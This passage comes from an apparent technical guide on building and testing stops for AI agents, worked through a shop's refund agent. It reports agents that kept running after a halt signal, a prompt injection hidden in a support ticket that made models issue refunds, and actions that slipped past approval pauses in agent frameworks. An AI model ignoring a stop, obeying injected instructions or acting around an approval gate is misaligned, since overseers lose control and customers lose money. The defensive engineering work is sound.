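The verifier comes last so that checking never delays an urgent stop. The shop should automate the watchdog step and keep any replacement ready so that an urgent stop doesn't have to wait for either. The proposal is a design for AI test environments and includes no measurements, so it doesn't show that the procedure would work in a busy company. But its list of things that can survive a stop also applies to the shop.

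The requirement should also state where the deployer's control ends. An opinion article in Gulf News notes that a provider's control over its own service doesn't extend to copies of the model that others run independently. If the refund agent uses a model that anyone can download, neither the shop nor the provider can promise to stop every use of that model. The shop can promise to stop only its own agents and the services that act on their behalf.

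### The state to stop in

Machine builders have long had to decide how a machine should stop. *Safety of machinery* (IEC 60204-1, 2016), the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines, has three stop categories. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* defines them by what happens to the power. The standard doesn't cover AI agents, but each category has a fairly close equivalent in software.

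| Stop category | Machine | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off immediately, and the machine stops uncontrolled | The shop kills the agent's process and revokes its access, whatever it was doing |
| 1 | The machine comes to a controlled stop, then power goes off | The harness refuses new refunds, completes or cancels the current one, then revokes access |
| 2 | The machine comes to a controlled stop, and power stays on | The harness pauses the agent between refunds, and its access stays valid |

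Cutting a robot's power immediately can be dangerous. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, a robot arm may leave its programmed path in a category 0 stop, which cuts the power at once, because each joint brakes as fast as it can. In a category 1 stop, which cuts the power only after the arm has halted, it keeps to the path. A walking robot would fall over if it lost power, so the emergency stop in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) leaves the power on while the robot comes to a halt. The researchers compare this to category 1 only tentatively, because they haven't verified whether and when the robot then cuts its own power.

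Software can also stop in a bad state. A refund consists of a payment, an entry in the customer database and a confirmation email. If the shop kills the agent after the payment but before the entry, the order still looks unrefunded, and whoever handles it next may pay the customer again. If the agent makes the entry first, stopping it before the payment may leave the database showing a refund that the customer never received. Either finishing the refund or never starting it would have been better than stopping partway.

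A category 1 stop avoids most of these half-finished refunds. The harness immediately takes away the agent's permission to start anything new, but leaves enough access to deal with the refund under way. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026) similarly separates the withdrawal of a robot's authority from its physical stop. The harness needs a deadline for revoking the remaining access, even if the refund is unfinished, because a refund that never completes would otherwise postpone the stop forever. Ordinary code, not the model, should deal with the refund, since a misbehaving model could use the extra time to do more damage.

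Category 0 is still the right choice if the harness may be compromised, because the cleanup code may then be compromised too. Universal Robots also uses it for faults in the safety-related parts of the control system. The shop would have to accept a few broken refunds and repair them using the payment company's ledger.

According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, a category 2 stop is only for changing operating mode and must not be used for shutdown in the event of danger. Pausing an agent while its access remains valid is similarly unsuitable in an emergency, because a watchdog could resume the agent or an intruder could use its password. Pausing is fine for inspecting an odd but harmless case.

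Some of the damage may be reversible. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), whose report contains the ten Singapore principles, describe a proposal from Google Cloud for "undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that people can reverse them together. The shop could reverse a database entry this way, but not a refund or an email that has passed its commit point. Before restarting the agent, staff also have to check whether each unfinished payment has gone through, is pending or can still be cancelled.

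### Responses short of a full stop

A full stop is a heavy response to an agent that has merely become a little too generous. Bengio and colleagues ask developers to provide milder interventions as well, and ask deployers to decide which anomalies justify which response. They describe a "containment ladder" from IBM's AGENTSAFE framework, which starts by limiting the rate of tool calls, goes on to isolate sensitive resources and ends with a kill switch that allows no recovery. For the refund agent, the shop might choose these steps:

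- slow the agent to two refunds a minute
- require a member of staff to approve each refund
- block the payment tool but let the agent look up orders and answer questions
- pause the agent between refunds
- terminate the agent and revoke its access

Mild responses are useful because most alarms are false when real trouble is rare. Suppose one hour in a thousand contains an attack, and the shop's alarm detects every attack but also goes off in 1% of the other hours. Over those thousand hours the shop gets about eleven alarms, of which one is real. Terminating the agent each time would close the refund desk needlessly about ten times, whereas slowing it down would disrupt little. Eide and Holt therefore recommend responses that disrupt little when the trigger is unreliable. They reserve an unconditional stop for breaches of hard safety limits, such as a robot colliding with something or pressing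 too hard.

A ladder can also waste time during a serious attack, because a shop that climbs one step at a time has to observe and decide again at every step while the agent keeps paying. The requirement should therefore let some events trigger termination immediately. One example is a refund above the cap, which means the code enforcing the cap has failed.

### How long the stop may take

The time limit should follow from the loss that the deployer can accept. Exposure, the most that an agent can cost before it stops, is

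exposure = L × (r × (d + c + s) + k)

where L is the largest loss per action and r is the number of actions per minute. The times d, c and s are the minutes needed to detect the problem, decide to stop and cut off the tool. The last term, k, is the number of actions already in flight, which the cut-off no longer reaches.

Suppose a fault drives the refund agent to its maximum of 20 refunds a minute, each capped at 50 euros. Staff need five minutes to notice and two to decide, and the harness then cuts off the payment tool in one second. The agent makes about 140 refunds in that time. With ten more in flight, the shop could lose about 7,500 euros. Because the refunds in flight may take a few seconds to arrive, the shop might promise a stop time of five seconds rather than one.

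The next table changes parts of this calculation and leaves the rest as it was.

| Change | Exposure in euros |
|---|---|
| None | 7,517 |
| Cut off the tool in 0.1 seconds instead of 1 | 7,502 |
| Detect the problem in 1 minute instead of 5 | 3,517 |
| Cap each refund at 25 euros instead of 50 | 3,758 |
| Limit the agent to 5 refunds a minute instead of 20 | 2,254 |
| Use both the lower cap and the lower rate | 1,127 |

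Making the cut-off ten times faster saves only 15 euros, because almost all of the seven-minute delay is the time people take to react. Engineers may still be tempted to work on the cut-off, since it is easy to measure. Lower refund caps and rates reduce the loss much more, and they work even when nobody is watching. Staff need only seven minutes to react, so holding each refund for ten minutes would prevent the loss entirely, provided that the stop also cancels the held refunds.

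The shop can also limit the total amount refunded. If the harness releases no more than 1,000 euros in any ten minutes, a runaway agent reaches the limit in one minute and then has to wait, so the exposure falls to 1,000 euros. This figure includes refunds in flight, because the harness counts each refund as it releases it. But the limit will sometimes block honest customers. At 2,000 refunds a day, the shop averages about 14 in ten minutes, and that number could easily double in the weeks after Christmas.

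Decision time depends partly on who bears the burden of proof. According to Gulf News, OpenAI says responders to its most severe monitoring alerts should pause the activity concerned unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, indecision at least leads to a stop. But if the shop took 30 minutes to decide, its exposure would rise to about 35,500 euros. It would do better to stop immediately and restart if the alarm proved false, because stopping immediately would reduce its exposure to about 5,500 euros.

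Five minutes to detect a problem may be optimistic. If the agent makes mistakes at its normal pace, nothing looks unusual, and the shop may learn of them only when someone checks the accounts. A full day of wrong refunds at the cap would cost 100,000 euros, far more than the fast failure, and neither the rate cap nor the total cap would catch it. The shop could find such errors sooner by having staff check a random sample of refunds every hour. Early warning may be possible for longer tasks. Perez cites work by Dhodapkar and Pishori in which a monitor detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. A refund takes only a few steps, so the shop would probably gain less from such a monitor.

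The formula also assumes that the loss from each action has an upper limit and that losses add up. Neither assumption holds for an agent that can delete the customer database, since the first action may do all the damage. A deployer that can't estimate L should require approval before the commit point or withhold the tool.

### Knight Capital

The time it takes to decide what to stop can be expensive. On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars when its automated system for routing share orders ran out of control for about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in the order that settled its case against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

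The system split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In late July, Knight installed new software on its eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one, and nobody checked the work. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had once counted the shares bought or sold so that it would stop when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the code and never retested the old function.

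The new software reused a flag (a marker attached to an order) that had previously switched on the old function. So when flagged orders reached the eighth server on 1 August, the server ran the old function, which no longer stopped when it should. The system made four million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails that named the router and an error involving the old function, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw large holdings building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control connected the limit to the router. Knight had already built automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies.

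Staff then looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked. Incoming orders then activated the old function on those servers too, which made the problem worse. Going back to the earlier version was risky because it returned the servers to a state that nobody had tested with the new orders. Disconnecting the router from the market would have been a safer first step. According to the SEC, Knight's technology staff lacked clear guidance on when to do so.

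The loss averaged more than 10 million dollars a minute. At that rate, a slow disconnection would also have mattered, because even a minute's delay would have cost more than most companies could bear. But Knight lost most of the time before anyone got as far as disconnecting the system. The SEC (2013) announced a 12-million-dollar settlement, its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

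### Kill functions in trading law

Knight broke Rule 15c3-5, a US rule from 2010. The rule requires brokers to have controls that block orders before they reach the market if they would exceed preset credit or capital limits, have erroneous prices or sizes, or look like duplicates. This makes the caps and rate limits in the exposure calculation a legal requirement. The SEC also faulted Knight for having no procedures to halt the router when the router behaved abnormally.

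The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) explicitly requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function, which lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues they use. Firms must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, since otherwise they could not cancel selectively. *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), treats an effective kill function as essential to managing risk and keeping markets orderly.

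The kill function applies only to unexecuted orders. Once a trade has gone through, the firm owns the shares and must deal with them separately. The regulation therefore also requires limits on the price, value and number of orders before a firm deploys an algorithm. Each year, the firm must test whether its controls, including the kill function, can cope with twice the highest message volume of the past six months. AI deployers would benefit from a similar test, because a stop that works when traffic is light may fail when thousands of requests are waiting. But the regulation requires firms to keep the test away from the live system, so it can't replace a stop drill.

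Trading venues must have a kill function of their own. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), they use it when a member who can't delete its own orders for technical reasons asks them to, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension. The shop could arrange something similar with its payment company, which could refuse the agent's refunds even if the harness had failed.

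These rules are a good precedent for the scope of a stop and for setting limits in advance. They are less helpful on timing, because "immediately" gives an examiner no number to check.

### A requirement for the refund agent

The shop could now write a requirement along these lines:

- **Scope:** all copies of the refund agent, any agents and programs working on their behalf, and all refunds that they have scheduled but not yet sent.
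- **Trigger:** an order from the accountable owner or a deputy, any refund above 50 euros, or an attempt to exceed 1,000 euros in ten minutes.
- **Time:** no refund from within this scope reaches the payment company more than five seconds after the trigger.
- **State:** the agent has no access to payments or customer records, and every refund is either complete in both the ledger and the database or on a list for staff to check.
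- **Restart:** staff have cleared the list, checked the configuration and reviewed any saved instructions that the agent will use again.

An examiner can test each line. If a refund arrives after six seconds, or is missing from both the database and the list, the stop has failed. The numbers suit only this shop, which should recalculate them whenever it changes the agent's caps, speed or tools.

Few companies appear to have tested anything of this kind. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a Kiteworks survey in which 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals worked for organisations without a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks sells data-security products, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

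### Stops that come too late or do harm

Garrett Gross, a security executive at Portnox, which sells access controls, argues in SC Media that a kill switch is "simply late" because the model has already acted by the time anyone uses it. He thinks the recent incidents were failures of access, and companies should restrict what each agent can reach and check every request.

He is right about harm caused by a single action. Stopping the system can't restore a deleted database or undo the leak of a customer list, so for such actions the deployer has to rely on narrow permissions and prior approval. The attack on Hugging Face also supports his point about detection. Perez reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents only four days later. Until then, a kill switch at OpenAI would have been of little use.

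But a lot of harm comes from repetition. The refund agent's first wrong payment costs at most 50 euros, and the stop is there to prevent the next thousand wrong payments. If Knight had disconnected its router within a few minutes, it would probably have avoided most of its four million trades. Gross's own proposal includes a faster stop, which cuts off an agent automatically as soon as its behaviour looks wrong. Companies need both restrictions and a stop, because restrictions can fail too.

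Stopping a system can also harm the people who depend on it. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that if a model suddenly became unavailable, the work built around it could break down overnight. Perez points out that halting one train affects others on the network, and that abruptly shutting down a chemical process can cause the release the stop was meant to prevent. Plant operators therefore shut equipment down in a set order. A company that relies on someone else's model may have little time for an orderly shutdown. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

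This objection is serious for a single switch that turns everything off, but much weaker for a narrow stop with a safe state and a fallback. If the shop stops its refund agent for an hour, about 80 customers wait longer for their money, and staff can handle the urgent cases by hand. A runaway agent can pay out 1,000 euros every minute, so stopping it is clearly the better choice. Fallbacks also make managers quicker to use the stop, because they know that staff can take over. ITPro recommends listing the processes that depend on each model and avoiding reliance on one provider. But a second model only counts as a fallback if the shop has tested it on its own refund rules.

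Some systems have no harmless way to stop. If an agent adjusted the ventilators in a hospital, stopping it without a replacement could kill patients, but so could leaving it running when it is faulty. Without another way to run the ventilators, the hospital cannot specify a safe state in its requirement for stopping the agent, and it shouldn't give an agent that job until it can.

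## Building and testing a stop that does not depend on the model

The shop requires that no refund reach the payment company more than five seconds after the trigger. Whether the shop can meet this limit depends on where in the system the stop acts. Staff could ask the model to stop, revoke the agent's access to payments or switch off a server, and each leaves different things running.

### Where a stop can act

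| Where the stop acts | What it guarantees | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | Nothing, because the model may ignore it | Everything |
| Harness | The agent's loop makes no new model or tool requests | Tools that are already running, scheduled refunds, other agents |
| Gate in front of every effect | No further refund gets the gate's permission | Refunds the gate has already released, and any path around it |
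| Credentials | The payment company refuses the agent once it learns of the revocation or the credential expires | Refunds it has already accepted, and requests that use other credentials |
| Network | No new message from the blocked machines gets out | Messages already sent, work on other machines, changes to local files |
| Computing hardware | The machines produce no more output | Copies elsewhere, and work already handed to other systems |

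Asking the model to stop takes almost no effort, but in the earlier experiment with six models, agents that received a halt signal stopped in only 28 of 120 runs. The other layers don't depend on the model obeying.

Switching off the hardware is a poor way for the shop to stop the system. The model probably runs on a provider's computers, which the shop can't switch off. Even if the provider switched them off, the harness could still send refunds it had already queued. The shop can cut the power to its own server, but that is a category 0 stop and may leave refunds half finished.

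Every layer misses something, so it makes sense to combine them. In Tallam's architecture, one component decides whether an action may go ahead, and separate controls on the network, identities, machines and data enforce the decision. The action proceeds only if every applicable control confirms, so a crashed control blocks it, which engineers call failing closed. Tallam works for a vendor and has measured only the deciding component, not a complete system with a live agent.

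### A revoked token that still works

Credentials need particular care because revoking one may not take effect immediately. Software often sends a payment service an access token, a piece of data that proves its right to use the service, with every request. Many tokens contain their own expiry time and a digital signature. The payment service can check both without contacting the server that issued the token. This is fast, but it doesn't detect whether the token has been revoked.

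Suppose the refund agent receives a token at 14:00 that expires at 15:00. At 14:05 the shop revokes it, and the shop's control panel lists it as revoked. But the payment service checks only the token's signature and expiry time, so it accepts refunds for another 55 minutes. At 20 refunds a minute and 50 euros each, that is 1,100 refunds worth 55,000 euros. The harness's limit of 1,000 euros in ten minutes would reduce the loss, unless the harness has failed or someone has copied the token.

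If the shop relies on expiry alone, stopping the agent can take as long as the token lasts. Five-minute tokens would reduce the worst case to 5,000 euros, if the agent can't get a new token after the stop. To meet the five-second limit this way, the shop would need tokens that last no more than five seconds. It would do better to have the payment company check on every request whether the token is still valid, or block the agent's account.

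The shop can also keep the token away from the agent. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which only the connector, the software that calls the payment service, holds the credentials. The connector must obtain a current permission immediately before each payment, so withdrawing the permission takes effect from the next request, even if the token is still valid.

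### Four things a stop should guarantee

Most companies don't write a harness from scratch. They use an agent framework, ready-made software that comes with functions for requesting approval, cancelling a run and setting a time limit. Khan's *Stop Means Stop*, a preprint from July 2026, tests whether these functions do what their names suggest. It breaks the operator's expectation down into four clauses:

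- while a run waits for approval, none of the effects that the stop covers occurs
- a rejected effect never occurs
- when the run resumes, each effect occurs at most once
- after the caller has seen a cancellation or timeout, no further effect of the run occurs

The frameworks' developers don't formally promise all this, but users could easily assume it. LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, says one of the most common uses of its interrupt function is to pause and ask for approval before a critical action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a "hard gate" that makes the agent wait for explicit approval before deleting data or sending money. Khan calls the gap between expectation and behaviour a contract mismatch and leaves the developers to decide which cases are bugs.

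Khan tested six frameworks: LangGraph, its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. His tests, called probes, run without a model. Each probe is the smallest workflow that could break a clause, and each simulated effect adds a line to a log at its commit point. Khan decided in advance what would count as a violation, so every probe has a yes-or-no result.

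None of the six frameworks satisfied all the clauses. In the five that can ask for approval before an action, another action running in parallel took effect during the pause for approval. CrewAI asks for feedback only after a tool has run, so Khan didn't count it on this point.

When resumed, both versions of LangGraph restarted the interrupted step from the beginning and repeated any effect that came before the approval request. If the shop's code paid a refund and then asked for approval of the next action in the same step, the customer would be refunded twice. Three other frameworks kept a record of completed work and didn't repeat it.

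Cancellation worked in some Python frameworks when the tool was written to be interruptible. It failed in all five Python frameworks when the tool ran on a separate thread, which kept running after the caller had received the cancellation. A deployer therefore can't tell from the cancel function alone whether it will stop a payment.

Timeouts varied the most. OpenAI's framework doesn't allow its time limit to be set on a tool it can't interrupt, which is inconvenient but avoids implying a limit it can't enforce. CrewAI reported a timeout only after the late work had finished and taken effect.

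### How an action gets past an approval request

Suppose staff currently approve every refund. A customer reports a broken kettle, and the model's reply contains two requests: one to refund 40 euros, and one to email the customer that the money is on its way. The shop expects both to wait for approval, but in a framework with this fault the following happens:

1. The framework starts both requests as parallel branches of one step.
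2. The refund branch reaches the approval request and pauses.
3. The email branch has no approval request of its own, so it continues and hands the email over for delivery.
4. When every branch has finished or paused, the framework returns control to the program that can pass on a human decision.
5. A member of staff rejects the refund, but the email has already gone out.

Even an instant rejection would have come too late to prevent the violations Khan recorded, because in every one the neighbouring action finished before the framework returned control. When he replaced the simulated effect with a real web request to a local server, the request arrived 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection.

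To check that his small examples weren't unusual, Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with three to eight operations, including exactly one approval request. All 577 effects in the same step as the request occurred during the pause. None of the 331 parallel effects due in a later step did, nor did any of the 363 effects that came after the approval on the same path.

These numbers suggest a partial remedy, which is to run each sensitive action only after it has been approved, never alongside the approval request. The harness has to enforce this order because the model chooses which requests to put into one reply. The shop must also decide correctly which actions are sensitive. An email has passed its commit point once the mail server has it, so the shop should make the confirmation email wait for approval too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* instead classes sending an email as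 a recoverable action, which an agent may take as long as the user is notified and can undo it.

Two exchanges on LangGraph's forum help explain the confusion. In *How to partially stop the langgraph workflow*, MSJavaScript wanted to pause one part of a workflow while the rest continued, and was told that an interrupt pauses the whole run. An interrupt does keep later steps from starting, but it doesn't pause branches already running in the current step. In *Parallel Nodes*, carmine-sacco asked how to cancel one branch when another fails. According to the reply, LangGraph stops the other branches after an error by default, but the check that triggers this ignores interrupts, which LangGraph uses for approval requests. A crash in the refund branch could therefore stop the email, but a request for approval would not.

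### How often models trigger the fault

The fault matters only if a model puts several actions into one reply. Khan ran four models on three tasks already known to be likely to produce such replies. GPT-4o triggered the fault in 133 of its 300 runs, Llama 3.3 in 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 26 and DeepSeek's model in none. The effect occurred during the pause in all 215 of these runs, out of 1,200 in total. When Khan sent the same effects through an external gate, none occurred during the pause.

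The live runs mainly show that real models produce the dangerous combination without anyone asking for it. The 215 leaks don't measure how often leaks happen in ordinary use, because Khan chose the tasks and set up the workflow so that the sensitive action ran beside the approval request. The random workflows had already shown that such actions always get through. GPT-4o also triggered the fault in 121 of 300 runs on LlamaIndex and 143 of 300 on the JavaScript version of LangGraph, so the problem is not confined to one framework's scheduler.

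On more ordinary tasks, models mostly looked things up in parallel and then acted one step at a time. Khan recorded 431 turns in which GPT-4o or Claude requested tools on τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for shops and airlines. The models requested sensitive actions in 71 of those turns and never combined one with a harmless lookup. GPT-4o put two or more sensitive actions into one reply in 9 of its 52 turns with sensitive actions, while Claude never did.

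So the framework permits the fault, but the model's usual behavior often keeps it from appearing. A deployer shouldn't rely on that behavior, because it changes with the task. When Khan gave GPT-4o tasks that required two independent actions, such as merging a code change and announcing it, the model requested both at once in all 500 runs. Issuing a refund and then sending a confirmation email is a similar task. On τ-bench, 45 of the 115 shop tasks and 15 of the 50 airline tasks require at least two such actions.

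Attackers can also cause the fault. Khan hid an instruction to issue a refund in a customer's support ticket and gave the ticket to four models 100 times each. GPT-4o followed the instruction 95 times, Llama 19 times, Claude 7 times and Gemini never. All 121 refunds went through during the pause meant to let a person reject them. None got past the external gate, even though it did not check for the attack.

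### Serialise, leak or check

Khan argues that any framework has three options if branches of one step can run at the same time and take effect independently, and an approval request pauses only its own branch. The framework can let a neighbouring action leak, meaning that it takes effect before a person has decided. Its scheduler can delay that action until the decision, but then the actions no longer run in parallel. Or a check outside the schedule can hold the action until the decision, provided that every action must pass the check immediately before it takes effect.

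This design argument seems right under its assumptions, though it is not a formal proof of impossibility. It also doesn't rule out building the check into the framework itself. Khan prefers an external check because a company can then use the same gate with several frameworks without waiting for each developer to fix the scheduler.

Taking turns may be good enough for the refund agent, because the shop handles about 2,000 refunds a day and would lose little if every email waited for its refund. τ-bench's agent does something similar by keeping only the first tool request in each reply. But taking turns doesn't stop a payment that continues on its own thread after a cancellation, or prevent a repeated refund when a run resumes.

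Companies might instead move to a durable-execution engine, software that records each completed step so a workflow can survive a crash. Khan ran his probes on Temporal, a well-known engine. It passed the repetition test even after a forced restart, because it returned the recorded payment result instead of paying again. However, a neighbouring action still took effect during an approval pause, and some work still finished after a cancellation or timeout. Khan doesn't count these results as broken promises, because Temporal's documentation doesn't guarantee otherwise. One tool did stop when cancelled because it regularly reported back to the engine, which is how Temporal delivers cancellations. Durable execution therefore helps with duplicates, but the shop would still need a gate.

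### A gate in front of every effect

Khan's gate, SoundGate, is a separate program. Before a tool acts, a short piece of code around it (22 lines in Python) describes the intended effect to the gate and waits for an answer. The gate identifies each effect by its run and a key, and checks in this order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this effect, refuse it as a duplicate.
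3. If someone has rejected this effect, refuse.
4. If the effect needs approval, hold it until someone decides.
5. Otherwise, release it and record the release.

The tool acts only after the gate releases the request. While one request waits, other branches of the agent can continue to read the database or draft text. A cancelled thread may finish its calculation, but the gate rejects its refund request at the first check.

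Each refund needs its own key, which must stay the same when the shop's code retries the request. If the code creates a new key for each retry, the gate can't detect duplicates. If the key is only the order number, the gate will block a legitimate second refund when both the kettle and the toaster from one order arrive broken. For full refunds, a key made of the order and item numbers avoids both errors.

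If nobody answers an approval request, *The Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests sending another reminder, taking a safe default or aborting. For refunds, the safe default is to reject the request. Khan tested a timer that rejects a pending action after half a second, and the rejection held even when a valid approval arrived later. The gate also requires each decision to carry a cryptographic code, because otherwise an intruder could approve refunds by sending the gate a message.

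An approval can also become outdated. Bhadane and colleagues give the example of an insurance claim for 4,800 dollars, which an agent may approve without a senior colleague because it is below 5,000. Before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to 7,200 dollars. Their system records the facts behind each approval and checks them again just before payment. In a scripted replay of 42 cases, it found 15 approvals that later events had invalidated. It held back 14 of the actions and took steps to compensate for one that had already gone through. The comparison system never rechecked approvals, so it could not have caught any of these. Some of the researchers also work for a vendor. The replay illustrates the idea but doesn't show how well it would work in practice. The shop has the same problem if a customer's bank reverses the original payment while the refund awaits approval.

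The gate adds little delay. In 20 simulated customer-service conversations, it released all 20 legitimate actions the agent requested, with a median delay of about a millisecond. This is a small sample, but a millisecond hardly matters when the model takes seconds to reply.

### Closing the paths around the gate

A gate can stop only the actions that pass through it, so it needs complete mediation, which means checking every action. Tallam also traces this principle to Saltzer and Schroeder. The refund agent's gate must cover every way the agent could send money, including ways nobody intended it to use.

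The simplest method relies on developers to wrap each tool in code that sends its calls through the gate. A program can search for calls they have missed, but it can't search other companies' software, and a single forgotten tool will make payments without the gate's check. In one of Khan's experiments, Llama produced names of nonexistent tools in 117 of 1,000 runs. A harness that passes unknown names to a general-purpose tool could open another path around the gate.

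It is safer to let the operating system block every connection that bypasses the gate. Khan put the tools in a closed network where they could reach only the gate. He also tested a filter in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that refuses connections to any other address. If the developers forget to route a tool through the gate, it fails with an error the first time someone uses it, and they discover the mistake before any money moves.

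Network controls don't cover a tool that writes a refund order to a shared file for another program to send later. Khan blocked such routes with further restrictions on files and on communication between programs. In his test, all three routes were open before he applied the restrictions and closed afterwards. These methods all run on Linux, and he didn't test equivalents on other systems.

Some paths lie outside the agent's software. Staff may be able to issue refunds on the payment company's website or edit the database directly. Bhadane and colleagues exclude such paths from their guarantee because a control can't intervene in an action that never reaches it. The shop should list these paths and either close them or state that the stop doesn't cover them. It should also check that the agent has no password for them.

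### Limits of the study and later fixes

Khan, an independent researcher, designed the probes, built the gate and tested it himself, so replication by others would be valuable. The framework tests are fairly easy to trust because each is small and produced the same result in at least three environments. They apply to particular versions, such as LangGraph 1.2.7, and others may behave differently.

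There is less evidence from users. Khan found 13 public reports of related failures, but none in which a user noticed that an action had gone through during an approval pause. This may rarely happen, or users may not notice when it does.

The claims about the gate hold only under complete mediation. They also rest partly on proofs about a simplified model of its code, not the program that runs. To connect the two, Khan fed 12 million random operations to both and found no difference in their answers. This is a strong test, but it does not prove that the two always match. The work also exposed two faults during development, one of which could have released the same effect twice.

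LangGraph's developers had fixed part of the problem with interrupts by July 2026, but their request for a general solution was still open. None of the frameworks appears to have announced a general fix since then. *Resume Means Resume* (2026), which appeared in August, proposes a machine-checked contract for saving, interrupting and resuming workflows. Developers could test against such a contract, but it doesn't change the frameworks by itself. Deployers should therefore run probes like Khan's on the exact version they have installed, and again after each update.

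### Testing the stop

The shop can test the technical stop on a copy of its system connected to the payment company's test service. Scripted requests should replace the model so the tester can create exact situations on demand. The drill with staff and a working system comes later.

The tester counts refunds in the payment service's records rather than the harness's log, because a harness that has lost track of a thread will also fail to log what the thread does. To avoid comparing two clocks, the tester can send the payment service a marked request at the moment of the stop and measure from its arrival. The tester must keep counting for longer than any delay built into the system, such as more than an hour if tokens last an hour. To catch scheduled refunds, the test must run past midnight or move the clock forward.

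| Situation | What the tester does | The stop fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy load | Sends refund requests at twice the busiest known rate, then orders the stop | A refund arrives after the five-second limit |
| Parallel actions | Requests a refund and an email together, then orders the stop while the refund awaits approval | The email goes out during the pause, or either action takes effect after the limit |
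| Retry | Has the payment service accept a refund but withhold its reply, then orders the stop as the harness tries again | A retry arrives after the limit, or the customer receives two refunds |
| Crash | Orders the stop, kills the harness or the gate at different moments, then restarts it | The restarted system sends or repeats a refund that the stop covered |
| Network cut | Cuts one connection at a time, then orders the stop | Refunds continue after the limit |

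Crashes are difficult to handle because the shop and the payment company keep separate records. Lecture slides from UT Austin explain the problem for software that creates a request on another company's service. If the program crashes after recording an action but before taking it, it may later skip that action, and if it crashes after acting but before recording, it may act twice. Because no single transaction can cover both systems, the slides recommend giving each effect a permanent identifier and looking it up in the receiving service before trying again. The shop should do this for every refund in progress when the system crashed.

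A framework's own recovery settings may not be enough. LangChain says that LangGraph's "sync" setting saves every checkpoint, a snapshot of the workflow's progress, before the next step starts. Khan reported that on some computers, a crash during this save could cause a completed step to run again, and several other developers reproduced the fault.

The old process may also survive a restart. If the shop's monitoring wrongly reports that the harness has crashed and starts a replacement, two copies may work on the same refunds. In *A checkpointer that accepts two concurrent writers still scores conformance_level = FULL*, a LangGraph user asks for a test that storage visibly rejects writes from the replaced copy. In 28 of the 56 configurations the user tried, the error signalling such a conflict disappeared without a record. The crash test should therefore include a case in which the old copy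 resumes after the new one has started.

In the network test, the tester should cut the connections between the harness and the gate, the gate and the payment company, and the owner's stop button and the gate. When Khan tested tools that couldn't reach the gate, the tools correctly did nothing. But if the button can't reach the gate, the gate doesn't receive the stop signal and keeps releasing refunds. The shop could have the button's system renew the gate's permission every two seconds, so that refunds stop when the renewals stop. A brief network fault would then also interrupt legitimate refunds.

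The tester should also make sure that the tests can fail. With the stop disabled, refunds must still arrive, because otherwise a broken payment connection would look like a working stop. Khan deliberately introduced five faults into his gate's code, such as reversing the check for duplicates. His tests caught all five, but one fault showed up only when two operations happened at the same time.

### What the trials can show

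The 3/n rule given earlier also applies to the stop. If 300 trials produce no failures, the stop's failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure disproves the claim that the stop always works, though the fault may be easy to repair.

Tests of a stop should count only the trials in which it could have failed. If the shop orders a stop while no refund is under way, success shows very little. Khan found no leaks in 1,200 runs with the gate, but only 215 of the models' runs produced the dangerous combination, so the gate was tested about 215 times. The upper bound on its failure rate is therefore about 1.4%, not the 0.25% that 1,200 trials would suggest.

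The trials must also differ from one another. Scripted software may behave the same way every time, in which case the tester learns little more from 3,000 repetitions than from one. Ordering the stop at random moments helps, but it can miss short periods when the stop fails. For example, if the agent sends a refund every three seconds and the stop fails during only 30 milliseconds of each cycle, a randomly timed stop has a 1% chance of landing in that period. There is then about a 5% chance that 300 trials would all miss it. The tester can do better by pausing the program at each point between the model's request and the payment, and ordering a stop there.

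No number of trials can establish that a stop will always work. A claim of determinism also needs a structural argument, meaning reasons why the system's construction rules out a late refund. For the refund agent, the argument has three premises:

- every path to a refund passes through the gate
- once the gate has recorded the stop, it releases no further refund from the agent
- a refund that the gate released earlier reaches the payment company within the time limit or not at all

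Designers can easily overlook the third premise. The gate might release a refund just before the stop, and the computer that should send it might then freeze for a minute. When the computer recovers, it sends the refund after the stop, even though the gate worked correctly. Khan's guarantee doesn't cover effects that the gate has already released. Bhadane and colleagues require that nothing relevant change between the final check and the payment call, but a message can still be delayed after that call.

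The shop could close this gap by putting an expiry time in each payment request and having the payment company reject requests that arrive after it. If the gate records a stop within one second and every release expires after three seconds, the last refund arrives within four seconds. That leaves one second of the five-second limit to allow for differences between the clocks. If the payment company can't check expiry times, the shop can still measure how long requests usually take, but it shouldn't call the limit deterministic.

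## Testing whether a model obeys a request to stop

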